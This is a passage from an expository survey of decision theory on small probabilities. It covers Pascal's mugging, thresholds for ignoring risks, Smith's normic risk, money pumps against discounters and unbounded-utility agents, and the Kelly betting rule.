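If outcomes are described in the most detail possible, every outcome becomes improbable enough to ignore, because a drill also releases plaster and wood in millions of possible mixtures and each mixture is a separate outcome. Another proposal, from Chad Lee-Stronach, is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome. A very detailed description may then leave nothing to ignore, since all the outcomes are about equally improbable.

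Kosonen would merge outcomes that the agent finds equally good or bad, so blue and brown dust would count as one outcome again. But if brown dust is even slightly worse, they are still two outcomes. Stochastic discounting is less sensitive to such small differences, because the chance of a harm at least as bad as the milder one is still 1 in 10,000. Tail discounting ignores a probability of 1 in 15,000 and leaves 1 in 30,000, so it still counts a third of the danger.

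Neither rule helps if an opponent divides the risk across several decisions. The opponent can offer one contract on blue asbestos today and another on brown asbestos tomorrow, and the agent will ignore the risk each time. Defenders of discounting have replied to Isaacs that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. Pruss likewise suggests trimming the possible results of a whole policy instead of those of a single choice.

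With a threshold of one in a million, this approach works well against Bostrom's mugger. The agent could refuse a different mugger like him every day for fifty years, and the combined chance would stay far below the threshold. With Monton's threshold, however, six such muggers would push the combined chance over the threshold, and the agent could no longer ignore it. The agent also needs a way to decide which choices belong to the same policy.

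The same thing happens when the probability is divided among people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air to entertain a crowd. Suppose the crowd has 100,000 people and the falling bullet has a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting any given person. If everyone applies Condorcet's threshold, they each ignore the danger to themselves and enjoy the show, although the chance that the bullet hits somebody is one half. In another of her cases, many asteroid defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an impact. If each operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

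Risk managers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that no such threshold belongs in a theory of how people should choose. The paper reviews attempts to find a less arbitrary threshold. One proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than natural risks of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon, are dangerous. Another is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had done any harm. Sven Ove Hansson replies by comparing three substances that each add half a percentage point to the chance of death, from a starting point of almost zero, 1% or 10%. Although the added risk is the same, doctors can identify the victims of the first substance, while deaths from the third can't be distinguished from random variation.

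Lundgren and Stefánsson think a sensible threshold would have to depend on how many people are at risk. Even a 10⁻¹² chance of death would kill about 100 million people if 10²⁰ people each faced it. This leads to a dilemma about how large a group to consider. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 500,000 towns an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of one death. A town that uses Buffon's threshold will ignore the risk, but the chance that someone dies somewhere is over 99%. If the authorities consider the whole population instead, they also have to consider the future and all the other chemicals they may approve. Nobody can do that, and trying to would defeat the threshold's purpose of saving effort.

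The dilemma is a stronger objection to the threshold as a principle of rationality than as a rule of thumb. A town council that can't analyse every risk may still need such a rule, and Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument gives it a reason to ask how many other towns use the same one.

### How much explanation an outcome would need

Smith thinks it is a mistake to use probability to decide what to ignore. Suppose he could get painkillers for a friend's headache either by driving to a pharmacy or by playing a kind of Russian roulette with a stranger's life. In an enormous pile of revolvers, one holds a single bullet. Someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at the stranger and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the game is less likely to kill the stranger than the drive is to kill someone. Yet most people would drive without hesitation and refuse to play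 the game.

Smith argues that the two cases differ in how much explanation a death would need. If the drive kills someone, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or a person running into the road. If the revolver fires, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation, given the agent's evidence. The more abnormal an outcome is, the lower what Smith calls its normic risk.

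He gives outcomes degrees of abnormality, starting with 0 for the most normal. Explaining "X or Y" only takes an explanation of whichever is easier, so

abnormality(X or Y) = the smaller of abnormality(X) and abnormality(Y)

The agent sets a threshold of abnormality, ignores outcomes above it, and weighs the others by their probabilities as usual. This solves the asbestos problem, because if asbestos dust of some kind is normal enough to count, then at least one of blue dust and brown dust must be too. Dividing a danger that counts into more specific ones therefore can't make the agent ignore all of them. A finer description can still change the agent's valuation, but Smith proves that for any decision there is a level of detail beyond which adding more doesn't change it.

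The rule also lets the agent keep its wallet, because a man who wanted a wallet but turned out to command nuclear weapons would need a lot of explaining, and one who turned out to have magic would need even more. But Smith only permits agents to ignore abnormal outcomes and doesn't require them to, so an agent that pays the mugger is not irrational either.

Whether an agent may ignore a genuine 1 in 100,000 danger depends on its kind. If it works like a lottery, the agent must take it into account, as they would even at one in a quadrillion. If it would take a mechanical failure and an unlucky coincidence, the agent may ignore it. Even a danger the agent takes into account may count for little, because Smith still weighs it by its probability. With enough revolvers, the expected harm is smaller than a headache unless a death is infinitely bad. Smith wants to allow for agents who rank a life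 above any number of headaches, and they can't ignore the danger however many revolvers there are.

Smith's own example of a damaged building shows how large a risk the rule might let someone ignore. Twenty supports hold up the roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing, and that any failure would need a special explanation. The chance of a collapse is then about 18%. But a collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, so the rule may allow someone thinking of moving in to ignore it. Smith leaves the problem open. He points out that an agent that ignores improbable outcomes could make the same mistake by treating each support's failure as a separate outcome. This is true of naive discounting, but stochastic and tail discounting group outcomes by how bad they are, so they take the collapse into account however finely it is described.

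Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

They first object that the rule violates statewise dominance, since an agent may choose an option that is worse in an abnormal state and the same in every other state. Smith suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. This repair failed for naive discounting, but it works here because Smith applies the threshold to states and ignores the same states for every option, so a dominated option can at best tie with the option that dominates it.

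They also object that the agent may ignore dangers that would be easy to deal with, such as early Lyme disease, which can have no symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the disease when booking a holiday. If they then found a bite, having the disease would need less explanation, and they might have to consider it again.

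Their last objection is that some of the most severe dangers are also the most abnormal, such as extreme levels of radon in building materials. Smith answers that a high level in one sample doesn't call for explanation just because average levels are low, although it would if careful tests had found nothing. But he accepts that the rule can lead people to ignore extreme harms, and thinks it should. Otherwise Balfour's shopper would have to choose a shop by its effect on the chance of nuclear war, whatever the prices.

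These replies show the rule is flexible, but they make it hard to check. An agent can compare a probability with a record of past events, though this may take a long time, but there is no such record for how much explanation an event would need, and two people with the same evidence may disagree about it.

Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticised the underlying idea of risk. On Smith's original scale, anything that happens in even one of the most normal possible situations has the maximum normic risk. It may then be just as "risky" as something certain, and a claim and its denial can both have the maximum. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, responds by extending the scale. He arranges possible situations in nested groups, with the most normal ones in the smallest group, and defines

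normic risk of P = (groups in which P is always true) − (groups in which P is always false)

For someone who has just woken up behind closed curtains, the risk of rain is 0, the middle of the scale. Once they hear drops on the window and see a wet umbrella, the risk becomes positive, because a dry day would now need explaining.

Smith applies this to two cases from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. One bomb will explode if a particular set of numbers wins a lottery. Another will explode if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, a hopeless football team wins by ten goals, and the King speaks a sentence of Polish in his next speech. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is the greater risk even if the two probabilities are equal. On the new scale, the lottery bomb's risk is 0 and the other bomb's is negative. Smith adds that even a risk of 0 is high for something as bad as a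 bomb, just as a probability of one half would be.

Hirvelä and Paterson also object that risks should add up. Smith thinks the longer scale partly answers this, but he regards the failure to add up as an essential feature of normic risk. The longer scale doesn't help the people under the damaged roof, because which outcomes an agent may ignore depends on how abnormal they are, and the scale doesn't change which outcomes are more abnormal than others.

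### Mugger and Moonshot

Kaczmarek starts with two offers. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children offers to release it in return for the change, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, and he thinks many people would do the same.

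A probability threshold can't explain this if the chances are about equal. Kaczmarek first suggests ignoring possibilities that are too far from the agent's picture of the world. Magic would overturn that picture, but snow would not. However, an agent may be unsure which picture is right. Kaczmarek imagines three possible events and three theories, and measures how far each event is from what one would expect under each theory.

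| | Credence | Distance of event 1 | Distance of event 2 | Distance of event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Theory 2 | 0.49 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The average distance is about 102 for events 1 and 3 and about 98 for event 2. With a cut-off of 100, the agent may ignore events 1 and 3 and treat event 2 as certain, although the only theory that favours it has a credence of 2%.

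He therefore defines an outlandish event as one that happens only under theories that together have a tiny share of the agent's credence. An agent may ignore such events. The spell is outlandish, but snow in Los Angeles is only rare, because it fits theories that nearly everyone accepts. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith would let an agent ignore the snow too, presumably because it would need a special explanation.

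This rule stops a mugger from winning simply by naming a larger figure. Nobody can save a quadrillion people by ordinary means, so a large enough promise has to be fantastic, and the agent can ignore it. But the rule offers less protection from lies about things that are possible. Kaczmarek admits that the warlord may never release the medicine, and the man who threatens a nuclear strike doesn't have to claim magical powers.

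Kaczmarek also worries about dominance. Suppose two outlandish bets have the same tiny chance of winning, but one pays twice as much. An agent that is free to choose which outlandish events to ignore can ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. Requiring agents to ignore all outlandish events would prevent this, but Kaczmarek is reluctant to say that everyone who takes a chance on such events is irrational.

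Under this rule, an agent still counts a 1 in 100,000 danger if it follows from theories that the agent believes. The rule is less reassuring when the whole danger comes from doubt about a theory. Suppose physicists give a credence of 1 in 100,000 to a theory on which their next experiment will destroy the Earth, and every other theory implies that the experiment is safe. They may ignore the danger only if 1 in 100,000 is a small enough share of their credence, so Kaczmarek needs a probability threshold after all.

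## Money pumps against discounters and against unbounded maximisers

An agent that treats small probabilities as zero can refuse a mugger, but it violates Independence, and an opponent can turn that into a certain loss. Kosonen shows how with three prospects:

- A gives nothing.
- B gives an even chance of gaining 1 dollar or losing 1,000,000.
- C gives 1 dollar.

Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 0.02. It prefers A to B, because a probability of one half is too large to ignore. Suppose it then compares two new gambles. One gives it a 0.02 chance of getting A and otherwise C, and the other gives it a 0.02 chance of getting B and otherwise C.

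The mixture with A gives 1 dollar with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.98 dollars. The mixture with B gives 1 dollar with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000,000 with probability 0.01. The agent ignores the loss, so this mixture is worth 0.99 dollars and the agent prefers it. It would still prefer it if the loss were a trillion. (These are the values under stochastic discounting. Tail discounting with a threshold of 0.01 puts the mixtures in the same order.)

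### From the mixture to a certain loss

The agent starts with the B mixture and knows everything the opponent will offer.

1. The opponent offers to exchange the mixture for an identical one that pays half a cent less in every case. If the agent accepts, it has no more choices to make.
2. If the agent refuses, chance decides whether it gets C or B.
3. If it gets B, the opponent offers to exchange B for A, free of charge, before anyone tosses the coin that settles B.

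An agent with foresight works backwards from the last choice, where it would exchange B for A because it prefers nothing to an even chance of ruin. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to holding the A mixture, worth 0.98. Accepting leaves it with the B mixture less half a cent, worth 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985, so the agent accepts and pays the half cent.

| | Gets C (98%) | Gets B and wins (1%) | Gets B and loses (1%) |
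|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, then keep B | 1 | 1 | −1,000,000 |
| Refuse, then take A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay at the start | 0.995 | 0.995 | −1,000,000.005 |

The agent ends up in the bottom row, which is half a cent worse than the top row in every case. It could have had the top row by refusing both offers. The agent's first choice is whether to pay, and paying ends the game, so it never has to predict how it would behave after making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz criticised an older money pump for relying on such predictions.

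The agent has paid half a cent to give up its chance of getting out of B, and losing that chance does more damage than losing the half cent. By ordinary expected value, the middle row is worth 0.98 dollars and the bottom row about −9,999 dollars.

If the agent ignores only probabilities below one in a million, which is a realistic threshold, the same trades earn the opponent at most about half a millionth of the prize in C, so extracting $5 would take a prize of $10 million. But the loss the agent ignores can be as large as the opponent likes.

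Some versions of discounting may avoid the money pump. If the agent measures every prospect against the B mixture it already holds, moving to the A mixture brings a 1% chance of being 1,000,000 better off and a 1% chance of being a dollar worse off. The agent ignores both chances, and ordinary expected value breaks the tie in favour of A. But Kosonen notes that the same agent pays if it is offered the B mixture rather than already holding it.

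### Ways for a discounter to escape

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. It refuses to pay at the start, because the B mixture is better than the same mixture less half a cent, and later exchanges B for A. This avoids the loss, but the opponent can reverse the trades. Suppose the agent starts with the A mixture. It pays half a cent for the B mixture, and if it then gets B, it exchanges B for A, which leaves it where it started, less half a cent. An agent with foresight would have anticipated the second exchange and refused the first.

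Myopic choice also defeats the purpose of ignoring small probabilities. Kosonen imagines an agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold just under 1%, and offers it a series of gambles, each with a 1% chance of success. The first offers 10 dollars at the risk of losing a cent. If the agent wins, it can exchange the 10 dollars for a 1% chance of 10,000 dollars, then exchange the 10,000 for a 1% chance of 10 million, and so on. Each exchange looks good by itself. The chance of winning eight gambles in a row is 10⁻¹⁶, the same probability Pascal gives to the mugger's promise in Bostrom's story.

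A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it as long as nothing unexpected happens. It could plan to refuse both offers and get the top row of the table. But if it then gets B, it must keep an even chance of losing 1,000,000 when it could have nothing instead, and it stands to gain only a dollar. Defenders of resolute choice can say that a plan is supposed to make people do things they would otherwise avoid. Kosonen answers that no reasonable plan could require keeping such a gamble. The loss can be of any size and almost certain. If B had a 99% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin in the mixture would be 0.0198, which the agent would still ignore.

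This objection doesn't depend on the money pump. If the agent could commit to keeping B at the start for free, it would, because that secures its favourite mixture. Defenders of discounting recommend judging choices together in other cases, but that doesn't help here, because the agent's favourite overall plan is the one that keeps B.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers A when the time comes, keeping B means acting against its preference, and its reason for making the plan no longer applies. If the plan changes its preferences so that it wants B, it avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable. An agent might also value sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is like caring about sunk costs.

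Under self-regulation, a rule proposed by Arif Ahmed, an agent avoids any choice that might lead, through its own later preferences, to a result it would not choose from the full list. Ahmed designed the rule for trades that don't involve chance, so Kosonen applies it to plans. Of the three plans in the table, the agent would choose the top one. But refusing to pay leads to the middle plan and paying leads to the bottom one, so the rule excludes both choices and gives no guidance.

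Kosonen also considers a narrower rule, which forbids paying for a plan that the agent could keep for free. An agent that follows it refuses to pay the fee, exchanges B for A and gets the middle row, which most people would think sensible. To exploit this agent, the opponent needs a different set of offers. The agent starts with the A mixture and can buy the B mixture for a quarter of a cent with the option of exchanging B for A later, or for half a cent without that option. It knows that it would use the option, so it pays the half cent. The rule allows this because the agent didn't already own the B mixture, but the agent has paid twice as much as it needed to.

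The agent could also prevent this by rejecting any plan that costs more than an otherwise identical one. But the opponent can change the probabilities very slightly, so that the plans differ in more than cost, and the agent will pay again.

### Paying to cross the threshold

Discounters also violate Continuity, and this can cost them more. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and holds a ticket with exactly that chance of winning 1,000,000 dollars. It values the ticket at 100 dollars. If there is also a one in a million chance that the ticket is void, the chance of winning falls just below the threshold and the ticket becomes worthless to the agent. The agent will therefore pay 90 dollars for a guarantee that the ticket is valid, while an expected-value maximiser would pay a hundredth of a cent. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the ticket was already valid, so the opponent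 keeps the 90 dollars without giving the agent anything new.

This loss is only almost certain, and Kosonen finds it less worrying than the other money pump because the agent gets something for its money. She adds that an expected-value maximiser with unbounded utility also accepts gambles that are arbitrarily close to a certain loss, as Pascal did. But the maximiser would not pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability.

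### A ticket worth more than any of its prizes

An agent with unbounded utility can also suffer a guaranteed loss. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values money linearly without limit and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. Each possible toss adds a dollar to the ticket's expected value, so Lin values it above any finite sum of money. But the ticket will only ever pay a finite sum, so once she learns how much she has won, she will pay to exchange her prize for a fresh ticket.

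Suppose a second ticket depends on a different coin. An opponent will announce the result of Lin's ticket and then offer to swap her prize for the second ticket, charging a fee of 100 dollars. She can pay 50 dollars now to prevent both the announcement and the offer.

1. Lin knows that she would make the exchange, whatever her prize turned out to be.
2. Waiting therefore amounts to having the second ticket less 100 dollars.
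3. The tickets are equally good, so this is worse than her own ticket less 50 dollars, and she pays the 50.

However the coins land, she is 50 dollars worse off than if she had waited, heard the result and kept her prize. Like the discounter, she pays because she foresees that she will later make a choice she doesn't want to make.

Planning without foresight doesn't help. In another example, someone across town offers Lin a second ticket and 100 dollars in exchange for hers. She spends 50 dollars on the journey, but when she arrives she learns that the other ticket has won only 16 dollars. She now prefers her own ticket, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer.

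The effect depends on extremely rare prizes. If Lin has won 16 dollars, she will give them up and pay another 100 for a fresh ticket only because she counts prizes that come after the 116th toss, which have a total probability of about 10⁻³⁵. Someone who uses Monton's threshold values the ticket at about 50 dollars and keeps the 16. Anyone who thinks the bank can pay at most a trillion dollars also keeps the 16, because the ticket is then worth about 41. The pump therefore works only on an agent who believes the bank could pay any prize, or whose credence that it could pay a given prize falls too slowly as the prizes grow to offset their size.

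### The same trades with losses

Russell and Isaacs note that their argument also works for a gamble that is worse than each of its possible results. Suppose an insurer puts no limit on how bad a loss can be, and has a liability that will cost 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Every possible cost is finite, but the insurer would pay any finite sum to be rid of it. It would pay a billion dollars, for example, although the chance of the cost reaching a billion is only about 1 in 540 million.

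To guarantee that the insurer loses money, the opponent needs a second liability of the same kind that depends on a different coin. This time the opponent will announce the cost of the second liability, then offer to take over the insurer's own liability if the insurer pays that cost plus 100 dollars. The insurer can pay 50 dollars now to avoid the announcement and the offer.

The insurer will prefer any announced cost to an unknown one, so it expects to accept the exchange. Waiting therefore amounts to taking the second liability and paying 100 dollars. Keeping the first liability and paying 50 dollars is better, so the insurer pays the 50. It would have been 50 dollars better off, whatever happened, if it had waited and then refused the exchange.

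Resolute choice seems harmless for Lin, who only has to keep her 16 dollars, but it is harder for the insurer to accept. If the announced cost is 16 dollars, the plan requires the insurer to refuse a settlement of 116 dollars and keep a liability that has a 1 in 64 chance of costing more than that.

### Why unbounded utility leads to this

Lin's preferences satisfy Independence when she mixes finitely many gambles. Russell and Isaacs trace her trouble to her violation of a stronger principle, Countable Independence, which also covers mixtures of infinitely many gambles. The principle compares two lists of gambles, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, each mixed using the same probabilities. If every Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, and some Y with a positive probability is better, then the mixture of the Ys must be better than the mixture of the Xs.

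A St Petersburg ticket is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of copies of itself with the same probabilities, since a lottery whose every prize is a St Petersburg ticket is itself a St Petersburg ticket. Lin prefers the ticket to any of its prizes. By Countable Independence, Lin must therefore prefer the mixture of tickets to the mixture of prizes, which means preferring the ticket to itself.

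The usual proof that rational agents maximise expected utility doesn't rule out Lin's preferences, because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. A footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the extra axiom needed for infinite lists of outcomes, which is like Countable Independence but omits the part about one option being strictly better. Lin violates this axiom too, because she prefers a fresh ticket less 100 dollars to every prize but doesn't find it as good as a ticket without the deduction.

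Bounded utility would prevent the problem, but Russell and Isaacs show that a weaker condition is enough if the agent also satisfies ordinary Independence. There must be no endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, or each at least twice as bad, measured from some fixed starting point. This still allows one outcome to be infinitely better or worse than another. An agent could therefore satisfy Countable Independence and still accept any amount of a lesser harm to avoid the slightest chance of an infinitely worse one. These money pumps wouldn't work on such an agent, but a mugger could still exploit it by threatening the worse harm.

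Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that Lin is irrational. Methuselah might say that, however small the probability, he would take that chance of enough extra years of life over a certain dollar. This seems coherent, but it leads to Lin's preferences. Limiting utility has odd results too. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that it would make someone give up a thousand years of happiness in the sufficiently distant future for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find such objections even stronger when the choice is about saving many people from harm.

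### Endless series of choices

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend unbounded utility. They agree that it can lead to a certain loss but deny that this shows irrationality. In one of their cases, Bill can accept any of an endless list of bets on when a fair coin will first land tails:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Expected value |
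|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 0.0625 |

Bet 4 also pays 45 dollars if tails first comes on toss 4, and the list continues in the same way. (Bet 1 loses a dollar if tails never comes, which has probability zero.) Every bet has a positive expected value, and the expected values add up to 2 dollars. Yet every column adds up to −1, so Bill loses a dollar if he accepts all the bets.

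Bill faces Pascal's bargain if he stops early. If he accepts only the first 20 bets, he loses a dollar in all but about two cases in a million, but he wins more than 3 million dollars if tails first comes on toss 20. Each further bet makes the big prize larger and less likely. If he accepts every bet, there is no last toss on which to win the big prize, so he is certain to lose.

Arntzenius and his co-authors reply that if Bill chooses all his bets at once, he should compare whole sets of bets. Accepting all of them is worse than accepting none, which is worse than accepting the first few. No set is best, so he could have done better whatever he chooses, but he is not required to choose the set that loses for certain.

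The same trouble can affect an agent whose utility is bounded. In Arntzenius and colleagues' example of Satan's apple, Eve may take any of the apple's infinitely many pieces, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking any given piece. If she decides one piece at a time, her best hope is to bind herself to a plan, such as taking a million pieces and stopping. If she can't bind herself, and believes that her present choice has no effect on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues say that rationality requires her to take every piece. They argue that she is then expelled because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

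Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) suggests rejecting this excuse, because it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Russell and Isaacs separate two ideas in it. The first is that it is hard to blame anyone for choosing a bad strategy when every strategy is worse than some other. This doesn't excuse Lin, who has only a few strategies, including one that nothing beats. The second is that an agent is beyond criticism if each choice is reasonable when the agent makes it. This would excuse Lin, but it would equally excuse people who violate ordinary Independence. An unbounded maximiser who relies on this second idea can't use Kosonen's money pump against discounters.

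Gustafsson seems to disagree with all of them, since *Money-Pump Arguments* maintains that expected-utility maximisers with foresight avoid exploitation even in an endless series of trades. In his example, an opponent keeps offering the agent a little more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay an extra fee. An agent that considers each offer separately never stops. But rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent could foresee that accepting the first would lead to the fee, so it should refuse the first, which contradicts the requirement. Gustafsson admits that the agent may have to pass up a sure gain, but doesn't count that as exploitation.

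This is compatible with Lin's loss. Gustafsson's agent faces infinitely many trades, but refusing one ends the series. Lin has foresight and makes at most two choices, but her ticket has infinitely many possible prizes, a case Gustafsson's book doesn't cover. His argument doesn't protect Eve either, because Satan can still offer her the next piece after she refuses one.

### What a money pump proves

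A successful money pump proves that certain preferences would lead an agent to a sure loss in some possible situation. Concluding that the preferences are irrational also requires assuming that preferences which force a mistake in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Someone who will never face a money pump could reject that assumption without losing any money.

A discounter might also object that the top row of the table was never available to it, because it was always going to exchange B for A. Kosonen replies that this is no defence, because the agent's own preferences made that row unavailable, and the money pump is meant to test those preferences.

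Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show which preference is mistaken. Kosonen's discounter could restore Independence by preferring B to A, but nobody would recommend that. The preference between the mixtures looks like the mistake only because of a separate judgement that an even chance of ruin is worse than nothing.

An expected-utility maximiser with bounded utility satisfies both Independence and Countable Independence, so nobody can exploit it with Kosonen's trades or Lin's. A mugger can still exploit it if the bound on its utility is high enough.

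## Accepting a small chance of ruin again and again

An agent that values money linearly can lose everything without meeting a mugger or a money pump. It only has to keep accepting a favourable bet. Suppose that in each round the agent stakes all its wealth on a bet that multiplies it by 1.01 with probability 0.995 and otherwise destroys it. On average, one round multiplies the agent's wealth by

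0.995 × 1.01 = 1.00495

so the agent accepts. After 1,000 rounds its expected wealth is 1.00495^1,000, or about 139 times what it started with. But the chance that it has anything left is 0.995^1,000, which is about 0.7%. If it does survive, it has about 21,000 times its starting wealth, and this one unlikely result accounts for the whole expected value.

After 139 rounds the agent is more likely to be ruined than not. If it never stops, ruin has probability 1, although its expected wealth keeps growing. The agent still accepts when it considers all the rounds together, because it prefers the whole series to a single round. In a long but finite series, ruin is very probable but not certain, and anyone who takes the other side of the bet loses money in expectation. That person wins the agent's stake 99.3% of the time, but otherwise owes about 21,000 times as much.

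### Fixed stakes and growing stakes

The long-run argument for expected value depends on the law of large numbers, which describes the average of many independent results. The law applies if the agent stakes one dollar in every round and covers any losses from other funds, so that each win brings one cent and each loss costs a dollar. After 1,000 rounds, the expected gain is $4.95 and the chance of being ahead is about 97%. After 10,000 rounds, the agent is practically certain to be ahead.

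When an agent stakes everything each round, its results multiply instead of adding up, so a single zero wipes out all its earlier gains. More rounds bring an agent with a fixed stake closer to its expected average gain, but they make ruin more likely for an agent that stakes everything. The long-run argument therefore supports accepting this bet at a fixed stake, but not reinvesting everything in it.

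Even with fixed stakes, the argument proves less than people often think. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100. One refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. The chance of a profit over 100 tosses is over 99%, but the largest possible loss is 10,000 dollars. Samuelson proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach, they must also refuse any series of such bets. They would refuse the last bet, which makes the one before it the last, so they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

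Dividing risk reduces it. The colleague should have asked for 100 tosses, each risking one dollar to win two. Similarly, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, so it needs twice as many owners to keep each owner's share of that loss the same.

Even when losses add up rather than compound, the policy with the highest expected value can be almost certain to turn out worst. In Kosonen's Pascal's Hell, each of Satan's offers that Pascal accepts adds fifty years of torture, for a total of a billion years if he accepts all twenty million. Partway through, Satan admits that he misread his manual and that the chance of winning is far smaller than he said, one in Graham's number (a number too large to write with ordinary exponents). He raises the prize enough to increase the expected number of happy planets from a thousand to a million, and Pascal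 is delighted. Satan then makes the offer on other planets, whose inhabitants all accept and live happily only in expectation.

Samuelson shows that always choosing the option most likely to turn out best can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose X wins $1 with 51% probability and otherwise loses $100, Y does nothing, and Z loses $1 with 51% probability and otherwise wins $100. X will probably do better than Y, and Y will probably do better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X about 74% of the time. Requiring a higher probability makes the circle longer but doesn't prevent it. For example, 100 options can be arranged so that each does better than the next in 99 cases out of 100, and the last does better than the first just as often.

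### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly asked what share of its wealth a gambler should stake if it can repeat a favourable bet indefinitely. Suppose the bet pays b dollars for every dollar staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake. If the gambler stakes a share f each time, then after N rounds with S wins and F losses its wealth has gone from W₀ to

W = W₀ × (1 + bf)^S × (1 − f)^F

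Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. The average growth per round is

(1/N) × log(W/W₀) = (S/N) × log(1 + bf) + (F/N) × log(1 − f)

As N grows, S/N approaches p and F/N approaches 1 − p, so the growth rate approaches

g(f) = p × log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is largest where its slope is zero:

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), and therefore f = p − (1 − p)/b

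For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly share is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the gambler's wealth. Since g(f) is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from one round, a Kelly gambler maximises expected utility under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function.

In the opening example, b is 0.01 and p is 0.995, so the Kelly share is 0.995 − 0.5, or 49.5%. The table shows the results after 1,000 rounds as multiples of starting wealth.

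| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 139 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 49.5% (Kelly) | 11.6 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 24.75% (half Kelly) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 7% |

The Kelly gambler gives up more than nine tenths of the expected wealth for a much better typical result, but can still do badly. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each start with 1,000 dollars and make 700 bets with an average profit of 14% on the stake. Under the Kelly rule, the median gambler finishes with 17,269 dollars, but the unluckiest has 18. Staking half as much lowers the median to 8,043 dollars and raises the worst result to 145. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* warns that with risky investments, the "long run" in which the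 Kelly rule wins can be very long.

*Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the Kelly share is always smaller than the probability of winning. A Kelly gambler therefore never stakes everything unless a win is certain. This is because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything makes the expected logarithm of wealth minus infinity, whatever the bet pays otherwise.

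This protects the agent from the opening bet, but it is an extreme form of the negative recklessness described earlier. An agent with a million dollars and logarithmic utility would give up $999,999 to remove a one in a googolplex chance of losing everything. A mugger can therefore take almost all the agent has by threatening total loss, even if the agent gives the threat only that small a chance of being real. If every option carries some chance of total loss, as most real options do, they all have an expected utility of minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. In practice people avoid this by including in their wealth something they can't lose, such as future earnings, but the answer then depends on how much they include.

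Logarithmic utility doesn't stop a mugger who makes offers either, because it has no upper limit. If the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger can get 1% of the agent's wealth by promising to multiply the rest by somewhat more than e^(10¹⁴).

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson spent decades arguing against the Kelly rule. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he grants that someone who follows it will beat him "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays grows. He says this is no reason for him to follow it, because he has his own tastes for risk. The rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic.

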